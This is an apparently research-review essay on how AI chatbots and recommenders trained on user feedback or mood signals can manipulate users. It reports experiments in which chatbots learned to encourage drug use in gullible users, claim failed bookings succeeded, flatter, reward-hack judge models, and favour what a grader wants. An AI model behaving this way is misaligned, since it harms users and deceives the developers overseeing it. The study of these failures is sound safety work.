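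Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) study this kind of selection in machine learning in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, their term for performative drift. They say that an incentive is present if some behavior would improve performance; this does not imply that the algorithm wants anything. The incentive is revealed if a learner with enough capacity and training would learn the behavior more often than by chance; otherwise it is hidden. They worry that a developer may unknowingly rely on an incentive staying hidden, then reveal it by changing the training procedure.

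Krueger and colleagues built two very small tests that deliberately include a shortcut. In the first, a program repeatedly guesses two random numbers that both average zero, so the best guess is always zero. But if one guess is above 0.5, the other number varies less at the next step and becomes easier to guess. The program can therefore lower its future error by making a worse guess now. Programs trained the standard way, which adjusts them to reduce their current error, almost never took this shortcut. They often took it when the researchers added population-based training, which trains many copies in parallel and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth.

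The other test is a prisoner's dilemma that a program plays against its own previous move. A program that cooperates loses half a point now and gains a full point at the next step. A program trained only on its immediate reward should never cooperate, but with population-based training many did, even when selection came after every move and rewards were never added up over a longer period. Krueger and colleagues suggest that selection was responding to a correlation between successive moves. A program that cooperates now probably cooperated on the previous move too, so its current score includes the point that move earned.

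A wellbeing app could easily reproduce that correlation. If one version has been teaching its users to write cheerfully for a month, it starts the comparison week with users who already sound cheerful. It then gets credit for that earlier effect, even though its training objective covers only the next message.

As a remedy, Krueger and colleagues propose context swapping, which rotates learners through different copies of the environment so that any groundwork one learner lays benefits another. An app could do the equivalent by reshuffling users between versions before each comparison. Context swapping brought the results of both small tests back to nearly normal, with some exceptions, but it did not work in the researchers' simulated news recommender. It also cannot remove a shortcut that benefits the learner immediately.

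Retraining is less worrying on its own than when selection follows it. A developer who refits a model to the latest data is looking only for the best fit, and the standard learners in the first test show that this can leave the shortcut unused. Selection begins when the developer keeps or discards retrained models according to how users look afterwards. The tests show that selection can find such shortcuts, but they included no people and don't measure how often real A/B tests find them.

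Chatbot training also selects on immediate reactions. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model towards answers that people rate highly, may reward the model for manipulating users. The report also says there is limited evidence on how large such effects will be.

### When planning matters

Planning matters when a route to a higher score lowers the score at first. Suppose the questionnaire in change D irritates people, so that the score drops to 0.55 in the first week before settling at 0.785. Real help gives 0.71 every week. Over three weeks, help has a slightly higher total, 2.13 to 2.12. Over four weeks, the questionnaire leads by 2.905 to 2.84, and its lead then keeps growing. A system that optimizes one week at a time would choose help, while one that optimizes over a month would choose the questionnaire.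 A month-long A/B test that compared only the final week would also favor the questionnaire.

*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) argues that a recommender that optimizes the sum of its rewards has an incentive to influence users' future states so that later rewards are easier to get. It may be impossible to make someone addicted in one step, but a capable system could do it over many steps.

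*User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2021) traces the incentive with a causal diagram. In its example, two students have clicked on the same three articles about student politics, Alice because she is interested in politics and Bob because his friends are in the photographs. The recommender has identical records for both, but they will respond differently to an article about federal politics. The diagram therefore includes a variable for interests that the system does not observe, and an arrow from each recommendation to that variable, because reading can change interests. This creates a path from the recommendation, through the user's interests, to later clicks and the reward.

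A system can learn to tamper through such a path if doing so could raise its reward. Kasirzadeh and Evans offer a test for whether a trained system actually does this. They imagine the same training process in a world where recommendations cannot affect the user's later preferences. If the resulting policy would ever recommend something different, the actual system is exploiting its influence. They found such exploitation in experiments with simulated users. For a wellbeing app, the imagined world would have to be one where the app can change moods but not wording, which a developer can build only in simulation.

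They also explain why most fixes for a related problem, in which a system interferes with its own reward function, do not carry over. The user is part of the environment, not of the reward function, which only counts clicks. Several of the fixes require that the hidden variable, here the user's interests, have no effect on what the system observes next, but without those effects a recommender would have nothing to learn from. The same is true of an affect model, which infers moods from their effects.

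Shortening the horizon is a remedy for only some kinds of influence, as *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) shows. In the paper's model, a person's evaluation of an action depends on their cognitive state, including preferences, beliefs and emotions, which the system's actions can change. In one example, Bob does not want to see conspiracy theories but would want to if he came to believe them. The system loses 100 points the first time it shows him one and gains 100 each time after that. If it adds up his evaluations over three or more steps, its best policy is to convert him. The paper proves a more general version for a simple class of cases. If people can reach a state in which they give higher rewards on average, and cannot go back, a long enough horizon always makes it worthwhile for the system to put them there.

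Clickbait is the opposite case. It gets a click now but loses trust later, so a system that optimizes only one step ahead will use it, while one with a longer horizon will avoid it. A flattering reply from a companion chatbot may work the same way. Longer horizons make more kinds of influence possible and give them time to raise the score, but they also make the score reflect some of the long-term harm.

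*MONA* (2025) tries to get the benefits of both. It trains a system only on its immediate reward and an overseer's judgement of how much each action improves future prospects. This gives the system no incentive to lay groundwork that the overseer would not recognise as useful, which would probably rule out the questionnaire if the overseer understood its purpose. The system could still cheat within a single step, which the paper considers easier to deal with. But a single step may be enough to raise a mood rating, as when a chatbot ends with "I'm glad you're feeling better now. How would you rate your mood?"

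### Rewarding only the intended route

If the trouble is that the score rewards every way of raising it, one could try to reward only some of them. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) proposes this for "delicate" parts of the world, where a good reward is hard to write down and deliberate action can easily do damage. A person's political beliefs are one example.

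In their example, an agent earns points for reaching an ice cream before it melts. The long way earns 1 point and the short way earns 10, but someone is standing on the short path, and an ordinary agent pushes them into the river. The path-specific agent calculates its reward as if its own actions could not change where the person stands. Pushing then gains nothing, so it takes the long way. If the person falls in for some other reason, the agent takes the short way, because it still responds to changes it did not cause.

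In a wellbeing app, the delicate part would be how people express and report their moods. It cannot be the mood itself, since the app is supposed to improve that. The score would then count the app's effect on mood but hold each group's wording habits at their old values. In the worked example, that means assuming that 80 percent of low users and 20 percent of the others write flatly. Change A still scores 0.71, while B and D fall back to 0.62.

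This is the right ranking, but computing it requires the true number of low users after the app has acted, and the developer doesn't have that number. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that beliefs and other psychological states are hard to observe, that someone has to decide which parts of the world are delicate, and that beyond a single time step even an experiment cannot identify the effects the method requires. They suggest estimating the delicate part from what would have happened under a trusted default policy or from how it usually changes, or holding it at its present value.

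Even with perfect estimates, the method also has the limit that removing the incentive to change something does not stop it from changing. Farquhar and colleagues call a part of the world stable if side effects are unlikely to harm it, and their method is safe only for stable parts. In their simulated recommender, where people grow more interested in whatever they see, path-specific training slowed the drift in preferences but did not stop it, and even random recommendations caused some drift. Change B may well happen without an incentive too, because users hide their moods to avoid tiresome sympathy, whether or not the app gains from it.

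### Limits on influence

Another approach caps the amount of influence directly. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, compare a person's expected preferences under the system's policy, π, with those under a baseline policy, π₀. If qₜ is the person's preference state at time t and d is a measure of distance, the influence at that time is

Δₜ = d(average qₜ under π, average qₜ under π₀)

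A policy is acceptable only if the sum of Δₜ over the whole period stays within a budget, B, which limits how far the system can move someone, and no single Δₜ is larger than a set maximum, which limits how fast.

For a wellbeing app, the effect of a budget depends on what it covers. A budget on changes in mood would restrict change A, which moves the share of low users by 15 points, but allow D, which changes no moods. A budget on changes in messages would do somewhat better. A limit of 10 points would block D, which reduces flat messages by 16.5 points, but allow A and B, which each reduce them by 9. The share of low users who write flatly distinguishes real help from the other changes. It falls by 30 points in B, by 55 in D, and not at all in A. Here too, measuring it requires knowing who is low.

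Choosing the baseline is also difficult. Kanwal and Tran say it might be minimal intervention in some settings and a human tutor in others, and they admit that comparing with no intervention is inadequate when a person is already on a harmful course, as in addiction. Depression raises the same problem. If someone would get steadily worse without the app, an app that only kept them stable would use up more of a mood budget every week.

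Carroll and colleagues propose a stricter rule, which permits a policy only if it is at least as good as doing nothing by the standards of every state the person could end up in. This protects Bob as he is and as he might become, but doing nothing is often the only policy that qualifies. They compare eight possible objectives, and each either permits influence that seems wrong or is too cautious to be much use.

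### Longer-term measures of wellbeing

Many objections to current chatbots are really objections to short-term ratings. Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that companies should offer at least one optional mode optimized for long-term wellbeing. Their example is a user who keeps asking for reassurance about a romantic interest's ambiguous signals. "They're probably just busy" is comforting and may be right. Repeated for weeks, it can delay an honest look at the situation, and ratings of single replies won't penalize that delay.

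In the mode they propose, users could choose whether the assistant acts as a concierge, a collaborator or a coach who challenges them, and could always overrule it. Developers would follow up with willing users days or weeks later, asking about regret and progress towards goals and using established questionnaires such as the Satisfaction with Life Scale and the PERMA Profiler, a short measure of flourishing. They would use the answers first for evaluation and then, where validated, for training. Because the answers are late and sparse, Anderson and colleagues also suggest signals that are easier to collect, including model predictions of how a conversation will turn out, based on part of it.

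Scoring the system on a later questionnaire about life satisfaction or regret would probably be an improvement, because it would count harms that take weeks to appear and would not reward flattery that soon wears off. But in the equations, this replaces one report with another that still depends on the system's actions. An assistant that has discussed someone's life with them for two months has had plenty of opportunity to affect what they mean by "satisfied", which events come to mind when they answer, and whether they answer at all. It could reduce regret by helping people decide well or by talking them out of regretting bad decisions.

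Anderson and colleagues answer four objections: that ordinary preference training is the right default, that long-term measurement is infeasible or invades privacy, that the plan is paternalistic, and that better product design would be enough. They do not discuss whether the assistant might influence the questionnaires. They require signals to be validated before training, but this helps only in part, because a questionnaire that worked well for people who had never used the assistant may work differently for those who have. Carroll and colleagues' results suggest that the longer horizon will remove some bad incentives and create others, and no one yet knows which effect would be larger for wellbeing.

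### Whether reporting better means being better off

All of this assumes that a person's reported wellbeing can improve while their life does not. Some would reject that and say that a person who sincerely reports feeling better is better off.

This view has considerable merit. No one else has direct access to the feeling, and an affect model is a poor basis for overruling the person. When someone describes a feeling differently, the feeling itself may also have changed. Someone who learns to call a racing heart before an exam "excitement" may dread the exam less, and on theories that make interpretation part of emotion, they now have a different emotion. The alternative is also unpleasant, because somebody would have to decide which contented people are not really well. Fekete, who defends people's freedom to alter their own minds, objects strongly to any official ideal of acceptable experience.

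The view does not justify change D, however, because the 225 low users whom the model overlooks avoided a questionnaire and so made no sincere report. Sincere reports can also be inaccurate, even if wellbeing consists entirely of how a person feels. In change C, 70 users came to sincerely report low mood because an app had told them their mood was low, though their feelings had not changed. People can presumably also be mistaken when they sincerely report a good mood.

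Cases are harder when the feeling really does improve. On one account of wellbeing, a life goes well when people get what they want, and most people want more than feelings. Fekete imagines a device that produces the exhilaration of understanding a proof without any understanding. One person might welcome it, while another who had worked on the proof for months might reject it completely. The device is similar to the experience machine in Robert Nozick's thought experiment, which offers the experience of accomplishing things without the accomplishments.

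Aristotelian accounts identify wellbeing with flourishing, which can include pain. Anderson and colleagues mention women in labour and athletes in training, who may be in great discomfort and still be glad of what they are doing. A more practical objection is that unpleasant emotions carry information. *Affective AI Safety* (2026) argues that unconditional validation gradually damages people's ability to check their beliefs and emotional responses against reality. A user whose chatbot soothes away every worry about a bad relationship may feel better each evening and stay in the relationship longer.

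People can be relied on to eventually notice and report a change in themselves as long as the system leaves their judgement intact. Carroll and colleagues describe Alice, who asks an assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later requests for junk food. An assistant trained to maximise her future satisfaction learns that soothing her concerns about health works better than encouraging her. She ends up eating badly and is sincerely satisfied, though she would initially have been horrified by this outcome.

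It is not obvious whether the earlier or the later Alice should decide. If her earlier self always decided, nobody could be helped to change their mind. Carroll and colleagues point out that a therapy chatbot trained on a client's initial preferences might encourage the unhealthy thinking that brought him to therapy. But if her later self always decides, the system has what they call "carte blanche" to influence her, since it helps shape the self who judges the result. Fekete makes the same point about a person who wanted relief from distress and ends up indifferent to things they once loved. Their contentment is part of the result, so it cannot be an independent check on it. Fekete would leave disagreements between the earlier and later judgements open to reconsideration, and adds that neither judgement justifies continuing if the person refuses.

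## Training experiments with simulated users

Experiments can test whether training finds shortcuts to a high score, but it would be unethical to train a chatbot on real people until it harmed some of them. Researchers therefore mostly use simulated users, which are programs, often language models, that play the person during training or testing. Researchers can make a simulated user as gullible or as guarded as they like, and they can read its mood directly as a number or label.

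### Training on thumbs up and thumbs down

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained chatbots to get good ratings in four kinds of conversation. In the first, the user tells a therapy chatbot about a temptation, such as drugs or theft. In the second, the user asks for a booking, and the booking tool fails without the user seeing it. In the third, the user asks whether to try something harmful for the first time, such as smoking. In the fourth, the user asks political questions that reveal their own views. Another language model generated roughly 128,000 opening situations, and each conversation lasted one or two exchanges.

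The main chatbot was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model that already had safety training. A second copy usually played the user and rated the replies. The researchers trained the chatbot with repeated rounds of Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), a method that needs only separate good and bad examples, not two replies to the same message. In each round, the latest version of the chatbot talked to the simulated users. The researchers labeled the best-rated conversations as good and the worst-rated as bad, and KTO made replies like the good ones more likely and replies like the bad ones less likely.

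At the start, the chatbot behaved well except in some of its advice about harmful choices. Within a few rounds, it was encouraging users who wanted to take drugs or steal. It learned to report failed bookings as successful, or to ask whether New York was worth visiting in such weather. It also learned to leave out the drawbacks of a harmful choice, and more users then made that choice. In this last setting, the simulator gave users a good experience if they made the harmful choice, which could raise their later ratings. Williams and colleagues call that unrealistic, but this setting is the most like a mood loop because the chatbot gained by changing what happened to the user.

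Most real users would probably not reward a therapist for recommending drugs, so a further experiment made only some therapy users "gameable", meaning that harmful replies could win their approval. Their descriptions hinted that they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot, while the other users' descriptions suggested independence. Even when only 2 percent of users were gameable, the chatbot learned to encourage harmful behavior in them and to give everyone else suitable advice. Encouraging harmful behavior in every user would gain approval from 2 percent and lose it from 98 percent, so a chatbot scores highest if it can tell the two groups apart. The effect also appeared when the chatbot was not told that the gameable users were gullible.

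Averages hide this kind of harm. If 20 of a chatbot's 1,000 users were gameable, and it gave harmful replies to all 20 but no one else, it would still behave well with 98 percent of its users. On public tests for flattery and toxic language, the chatbot trained with 2 percent gameable users scored about the same as the original.

The researchers tried two remedies. They first mixed ordinary safety examples into every round, up to 75 percent of the training data. This barely reduced the harmful behavior but improved the chatbot's scores on the public tests, so a developer relying on those tests would have thought it had worked. They then had another model, GPT-4o-mini, remove conversations with harmful replies before training. Filtering often helped, but none of the four versions they tried was clearly best. In the booking conversations, it stopped the chatbot from lying about bookings, but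 the chatbot learned to steer users away from booking instead, which was harder to detect. In the therapy conversations, the filter caught most of the harmful replies, but the chatbot could still learn to produce them from the borderline cases that remained.

When the researchers asked a trained chatbot to write out its reasoning, it almost always defended harmful advice as good for the user's well-being. Such reasoning may not reflect how a model reaches its answer. Still, a developer checking it for hostile intentions would have found few.

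These results date from 2024, and the largest model tested had 27 billion parameters and was far weaker than today's leading systems. Williams and colleagues expected longer planning horizons to make manipulation worse, but training over up to ten steps was too unstable to test this. Some evidence comes from outside simulations. Williams and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Wen and colleagues in which training on human evaluators' feedback led models to mislead the evaluators. In 2025, OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update that had become too flattering after training partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The emotion-reward experiments of 2025 and 2026 did not test for a susceptible minority of users, so the evidence that models target such users still comes mainly from the 2024 simulations.

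### Rewarding a simulated user's emotion

A thumbs up is only loosely related to mood. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *RLVER*, used the simulated user's emotion itself as the reward. They trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-7B, to act as a supportive friend, while a larger model, DeepSeek-V3, played the user with a personality, a backstory and a hidden goal. After each reply, the simulator wrote down how the character took it, moved an emotion score between 0 and 100 up or down by at most 10 points, and answered in keeping with the new score. The reward for the conversation was

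r = e_T / 100

where e_T is the emotion score after the last turn. A conversation that leaves the simulated user at 80 therefore earns 0.8.

The best version, which wrote out its reasoning before each reply, raised the average final score on 100 test scenarios from 13.3 to 79.2. The share of conversations that reached the maximum score rose from 2 to 42 percent, and the share that ended below 10 fell from 76 to 9 percent. The model lost very little mathematical ability.

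By default, though, the same simulator trained and tested the model. In *PERM*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) later ran the released RLVER model on EQ-Bench3, where a language model judges how well responses handle difficult social situations. The RLVER model scored 61.8 out of 100, up from 60.1 before training. The two tests measure different skills, so the gains need not match, but a gain of almost 66 points with the simulator and under 2 on EQ-Bench3 suggests that much of what the model learned was specific to the simulator.

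Some of the simulated users had hidden goals that could have taught the chatbot to flatter them. In 66 of the 500 training scenarios, the user believes they did nothing wrong and wants the chatbot to agree. In another 57, the user wants sincere praise for what they did. Agreement and praise therefore raise the emotion score in those scenarios whether or not the user deserves them. Flattery would not have worked in every scenario, because other simulated users wanted a critical analysis or help with reflecting on their own behavior. The RLVER team's main check for reward hacking, which means raising the reward without doing the intended task better, tested whether higher scores came from longer replies. They did not, which rules out padding, but the check did not test for flattery.

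Feng, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *All Learning Has an Emotional Basis, So Does Task-Oriented Dialogue*, reward improvement relative to other possible replies. Their booking assistant, LUSTER, contains more of the loop than RLVER does. It labels the user's emotion, takes the label into account when it writes a reply, and receives a reward that depends on the user's next emotion. During training it drafts several replies to the same message, and the simulator returns the emotion that would follow each one. Positive emotions count as +1, neutral ones as 0 and negative ones as −1. The reward for a draft is

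r = (M − average M of all the drafts) / σ

where M is the draft's emotion value and σ is the standard deviation of the values. If four drafts lead to +1, 0, 0 and −1, the average is 0 and σ is about 0.71, so the rewards are about 1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. If every draft leads to the same emotion, the researchers discard the set. The comparison is always between replies to the same person at the same moment, so the assistant gains nothing from users who would have been cheerful anyway.

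Trained on this reward alone, LUSTER raised the simulated users' average sentiment from 0.327 to 0.404, but the share of conversations in which it completed the task fell from 54.4 to 49.0 percent. It also left out or invented more details. Feng and colleagues suggest that a simulated user may react well to a reply even when its information is wrong or incomplete. With a different underlying language model, however, the same reward raised task completion from 47.2 to 49.8 percent. With the original model, adding a second reward for completing the task gave the highest completion rate, 58.0 percent, but a smaller gain in sentiment, to 0.352.

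Feng and colleagues also tested the finished system on paid crowd workers. Afterwards, the workers rated their feelings at 4.22 out of 5 on average, compared with 4.05 for a version without the emotion components and reward training. This advantage is uncertain because the paper reports statistical significance only for comparisons with an older system. The workers were completing assigned tasks and wrote much shorter requests than the simulated users, so their ratings can't show how people would write to the assistant after months of receiving sympathy from it.

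### Reward hacking by companion chatbots

*Echo-N1* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) reports more obvious reward hacking. The rewards for the paper's companion chatbot came from judge models that read its replies, not from a simulated user's emotion. When a general-purpose language model judged whether the replies sounded human, the reward kept rising while the replies became strange. Another judge saw each reply without the preceding conversation, and the chatbot learned to sound natural while ignoring the conversation's logic. A third gave each reply a single empathy score and favored long replies, so the chatbot's replies soon grew to the maximum length.

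That third judge had done well beforehand, preferring the better reply in 98 percent of held-out examples. The judge that the team eventually used scored 93 percent on a stricter test, in which it had to be right whichever reply came first. Accuracy on existing replies was therefore a poor predictor of how a judge would perform once a chatbot started producing replies to score highly with the judge. An affect model could fail in the same way, reading ordinary messages well but still being easy for an optimizer to exploit. Having the empathy judge compare each reply with a fixed reference answer delayed the failure from about 3,000 training samples to about 4,000 but didn't prevent it.

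PERM adds a judge whose job is to object. Three scores rate how well the model understood the user, how well it expressed that understanding, and how the user would probably receive the reply. The reward combines them with a harmonic mean, which a single low score pulls down sharply. Scores of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3 give 0.54, for example, where an ordinary average would give 0.70. A "bystander" judge then penalises replies that are repetitive, inaccurate or flattering:

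r = r_emp + λ(b − 1)

Here r_emp is the combined empathy score, b is the bystander's score from 0 to 1, and λ sets the strength of the penalty.

When the penalty was weak or absent, the model drifted towards fawning replies that did not solve the user's problem. Removing the penalty raised the model's warmth on EQ-Bench3 from 12.7 to 13.1 out of 20, but lowered its score for practical emotional intelligence from 13.4 to 12.5. Too strong a penalty made the model cautious and slowed its gains in empathy. In a separate test with 68 people, participants preferred the PERM model's empathy to the untrained model's 62.5 percent of the time on one set of scenarios and 68.8 percent on another. However, they were judging replies to invented situations, which is easier than noticing that a chatbot has been flattering you. The bystander reads the same text as the other judges, so it can catch flattery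 in a reply but has no independent evidence about anyone's mood.

Each of these hacks suited a particular judge. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (July 2026), Højmark and colleagues tested whether training can also produce a general tendency to please the grader. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 from successive stages of one training run without safety training, and taught each version that its grader wanted something different from what its users or developers wanted. Later versions more often did what they had been taught the grader wanted. The experiment wasn't about emotions, and o3 is no longer a leading model. But if companion chatbots acquire the same tendency, a more accurate mood score will not by itself stop them from pursuing the score where it differs from the user's mood.

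### Simulated audiences for recommenders

Recommender simulations can follow a whole population for longer than a conversation lasts. In the news simulation by Krueger and colleagues, a program predicts which articles visitors will click, and its recommendations can change both who comes back and what interests them. The program's training rewards accurate predictions, not changes in the audience. When the researchers again added population-based training, predictions improved faster, but visitors' interests and the mix of visitors also changed faster and further. This extends the result from their two tiny tests to something more like a product, although the researchers wrote the rules for how visitors changed.

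*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022), by Carroll and colleagues, presents a method for detecting such changes before anyone deploys the recommender. The method first uses records of past interactions to train a model of users, including how their preferences change over time. The model then predicts how a new recommender would shift those preferences. The developer chooses which shifts count as safe, such as those that would happen without the recommender's interference, and penalizes the recommender for causing others. In simulations, recommenders trained with the penalty avoided manipulative behavior and still generated engagement.

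Because the users were simulated, the researchers knew their true preferences and could check the estimates against them. A developer would not know real users' true preferences, so a model trained on real records has to infer them from behavior. If people start choosing differently because they distrust the recommender, the model may wrongly infer that their tastes have changed.

Mollabagher and Naghizadeh (2025), in *The Feedback Loop Between Recommendation Systems and Reactive Users*, study users who do respond in this way. A user's opinion, x, lies between −1 and 1, and the platform recommends an item at position u on the same scale. The opinion then changes according to whether the user clicks:

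| User's choice | Next opinion |
|---|---|
| Clicks | αx₀ + βx + (1 − α − β)u |
| Skips | (αx₀ + βx) / (α + β) |

Here x₀ is the user's original opinion, and α and β are the weights on the original and latest opinions. If a user always clicks on the same recommendation u, their opinion settles at ηx₀ + (1 − η)u, where η = α/(1 − β). At that point the first formula leaves the opinion unchanged. Suppose α is 0.4, β is 0.3, the user starts at −1 and the platform always recommends +1. Then η is about 0.57, and the user settles at about −0.14, close to neutral.

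Users who keep reducing their clicks eventually stop clicking, and their opinions drift back to −1. Those who cut back only when their opinion has moved too far can keep using the platform and stay within a limit they chose. They give up some enjoyment, but the paper identifies conditions under which they still do better overall than users who always click.

In the paper's numerical experiments, users may skip an item because it bores them or because they find it too persuasive. The platform mostly repeats whatever has earned it the highest reward, and a skipped item earns nothing, so it treats both kinds of skip the same way. A companion app could make the same mistake about a user who stays away because they fear becoming dependent on it. In the model, however, users remember exactly where they started and can measure how far they have moved, which few people could do with their moods.

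### How the simulated users express their moods

The example of a thousand users showed the difference between changes in mood and changes in how people express their moods. Most of these simulations can't show changes in expression, because the link between a simulated user's state and its words, ratings or clicks is fixed throughout the experiment.

| Simulation | What the system can change | What links the user's state to the signal |
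|---|---|---|
| Williams and colleagues | Users' choices and, in one setting, their experiences | Fixed instructions for rating replies |
| RLVER | The emotion score | Fixed instructions for each level of emotion |
| LUSTER | The next emotion | A user simulator built beforehand |
| Krueger and colleagues | Interests and the mix of visitors | A fixed rule for clicks |
| Carroll and colleagues (2022) | Preferences | A fixed rule for choices |
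| Mollabagher and Naghizadeh | Opinions | Clicking rules, one of which responds to the user's own drift |

RLVER's instructions explicitly tie the character's replies to its mood score. At a score of 100 the character may thank the chatbot and say goodbye, and between 10 and 40 its replies are fairly negative. The backstory, written before the conversation starts, also sets out how the character behaves in high and low moods. A language model playing the character might hold something back within a conversation, but it carries no memory of the chatbot into the next, so it never learns over several weeks that sounding cheerful stops unwanted sympathy. Experiments like this can show a system exploiting a score, but not drift in human expression.

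RLVER also omits estimating mood from messages, the step at which a deployed app would misread someone. Its reward is the emotion score inside the simulator. LUSTER does estimate emotion from messages, but its reward comes from the simulator's emotion label. In both cases, the reward would still depend on the simulated emotion even if the simulated user's wording became misleading.

One comparison in the RLVER paper suggests how more guarded users might affect a chatbot's performance. The model that had scored 79.2 with the original simulator scored 59.6 with a second one that revealed less about its feelings and needs. A model trained with the guarded simulator did even worse with it, scoring 44.7. But the guarded simulator was also harder to please, so its reticence may explain only part of the drop. It was also guarded from the start, rather than in response to anything the chatbot had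 done.

A researcher could easily give simulated users a memory and a rule for hiding their moods from an app that gives them unwanted attention. The simulation would then produce performative drift and could show how much damage a given amount of hiding would do or which monitoring methods would detect it. But the amount of hiding would be the researcher's assumption. Williams and colleagues likewise set the share of gameable users in their experiments at 2 percent to see whether a small minority was enough, not because anyone had counted such users.

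## Laboratory experiments on how people change their reports and expression

Unlike most simulated users, real people can guess what a system is designed to detect and change what they show it. Laboratory experiments test whether they do. Researchers randomly assign people to different versions of a system, or to different descriptions of the same one, and compare what they say, write or click. Random assignment makes the cause of a difference fairly clear. However, most sessions last only minutes, each experiment covers one step of the loop, and few concern mood.

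The results of several experiments are given as d, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation. A d of 0.3 means the averages are three-tenths of a standard deviation apart.

### When a device names the feeling

People sweat more when they are aroused, and sweat makes skin conduct electricity better. Skin conductance therefore reveals something about arousal but little about whether a feeling is pleasant or unpleasant, so excitement and dread can look alike. *On Being Told How We Feel* (2018) used this ambiguity in an experiment in which 64 people received feedback from a skin-conductance sensor. The system presented the feedback as showing that they were "alert and engaged", as showing that they were "stressed", or without any description. People's judgements of their own emotions followed the description. Participants reported ways of testing whether the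 system was right, but they still deferred to it, and some overrode their own judgement because they believed it had privileged information about their emotions. In a separate survey of 188 people, many expected automatic stress and emotion trackers to measure feelings objectively, which may help explain the deference.

This is the closest experimental counterpart to change C in the example of a thousand users, where an app's label changed what people reported but not what they felt. The experiment can't confirm that feelings stayed the same, because people judged their own emotions and someone who is told they are stressed may become stressed. Either way, a developer who checked the system against those self-judgements would have mistaken its influence for accuracy.

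The researchers chose the descriptions, so no affect model was involved. Nobody appears to have repeated the experiment with a current chatbot, which could name a feeling during a conversation, give reasons and answer objections. These abilities might make its descriptions more persuasive or give people more chances to dispute them.

Feedback about the body does not always change emotional judgements. In *Somatosensory false feedback biases emotional ratings through interoceptive embodiment*, people received false physiological feedback in 20-second blocks while they rated the emotion in other people's faces. Despite the title, the feedback had no average effect on the ratings, and the researchers then looked for effects that varied over time. This does not contradict the skin-conductance result, because the participants were rating other people rather than themselves. A word such as "stressed"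 may also influence people more than a bodily signal does, since they need a word when someone asks how they feel.

Access to one's own mood readings might also change later readings. Kadoya, Fukuda and Khan (2024), in *Could Having Access to Real-Time Data on Your Emotions Influence Subsequent Behavior?*, followed 30 employees of a Japanese insurance company for ten working days. Software classified the workers' emotions from a wristband's pulse data, and a randomly chosen half could look up the results on their phones. After adjustment for characteristics such as age and marital status, the software classified the workers with access as angry for 13 percentage points more of their working time than the others, and as happy for 14 points less. Without that adjustment, the gap in anger was 7 points and no longer statistically significant. The gap in happiness was not significant at the usual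 5 percent level in either analysis. The researchers did not check whether anyone had looked at the readings. With so few people, the differences may well be due to chance.

### When people reject the reading

In *The Data-Expectation Gap* (2025), a study of smartwatches, users trusted themselves over the watch when they were certain how they felt. But readings that suggested they were worse than they felt sometimes worried them. More positive readings made some users feel better, while a few felt that the watch had dismissed their bad mood. The sample was small, but certainty is a plausible explanation for why people accept some readings and reject others. A device's suggestion is more useful to someone who feels vaguely on edge than to someone who knows they are angry after an argument.

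People may also find it easier to dispute an analysis of their own words, because they know what they meant. In *Emotionally Aware Moderation*, Su, Zierau and colleagues (2025) asked people to reply to a social media comment that condemned abortion. Before posting, one group could see an analysis of the emotions in their own draft, with advice on making it more neutral. A second group saw an analysis of the comment they were answering, and a control group saw none. Of the 36 people who saw an analysis of their own draft, 21 liked the system or the idea behind it, but seven called it inaccurate and four said it did not match what they felt. One wrote that "obviously I know how I feel (and better than an algorithm)." Another felt censored, which none of the 28 people who saw an analysis of someone else's comment reported.

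One participant had mentioned rape in an argument about when abortion is necessary. When the participant deleted the word, the "fear" score fell, but they said they had never been afraid. The software counted emotional words, and a modern language model would probably not make that mistake. But any system that shows people its readings lets them find out which words change the score, so they can change it without feeling any different, as this participant did.

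The experiment does not show that people generally learn to sound calmer. The final comments of people who saw their own readings scored higher than the control group's for anger (10.9 against 6.6 percent) and sadness (20.2 against 14.1 percent), and lower for happiness, but none of these differences was statistically significant. Su and colleagues also excluded 58 of the 161 people they recruited, mostly or entirely because they could not correctly recall what feedback they had received. Excluding people after the feedback weakens the random assignment, because the remaining groups may no longer be comparable.

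More recent AI can rewrite a person's account as well as label it. Yang, Yessenbayev and colleagues (2026), in *Rewriting the Self*, asked 28 people, nearly all of them graduate students, to write about something stressful. GPT-4o then rewrote each text in the first person, using cognitive reframing, a therapeutic technique for finding a more constructive view of a problem. These were the average changes after people read the new version:

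| Measure | Scale | Average change |
|---|---|---|
| Negative feelings | 1 to 5 | −0.61 |
| Positive feelings | 1 to 5 | +0.05 |
| Text fits who I am now | 1 to 5 | −1.29 |
| Text fits who I would like to be | 1 to 5 | +0.61 |
| Text feels like mine | 1 to 5 | −1.93 |

People felt somewhat less bad, but the text seemed much less like their own. One participant complained that the rewrite had "smoothed over all the jagged parts" of her story. Another, whose visa prevented him from visiting his family, dismissed a line about finding ways to stay connected as "empty talk". Others readily adopted the new version, and one said the suggestions felt as though they were "really coming from me". Participants whom Yang and colleagues allowed to edit the rewrites softened overconfident claims and corrected misreadings.

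The study had no comparison group, so some of the relief might have come from writing the story down or from a few minutes passing. If a journaling app stored the rewritten text and an affect model later analyzed it, the model would infer the person's mood from GPT-4o's wording. The person might really feel better, but probably by less than the text suggests.

People who reject a system's reading of their mood may keep it from influencing their self-reports, but they may still reword their messages to avoid a label they find wrong or insulting, as users did in change B. An affect model can therefore lose accuracy with its most sceptical users, even though they know how they feel.

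### Writing with suggested words

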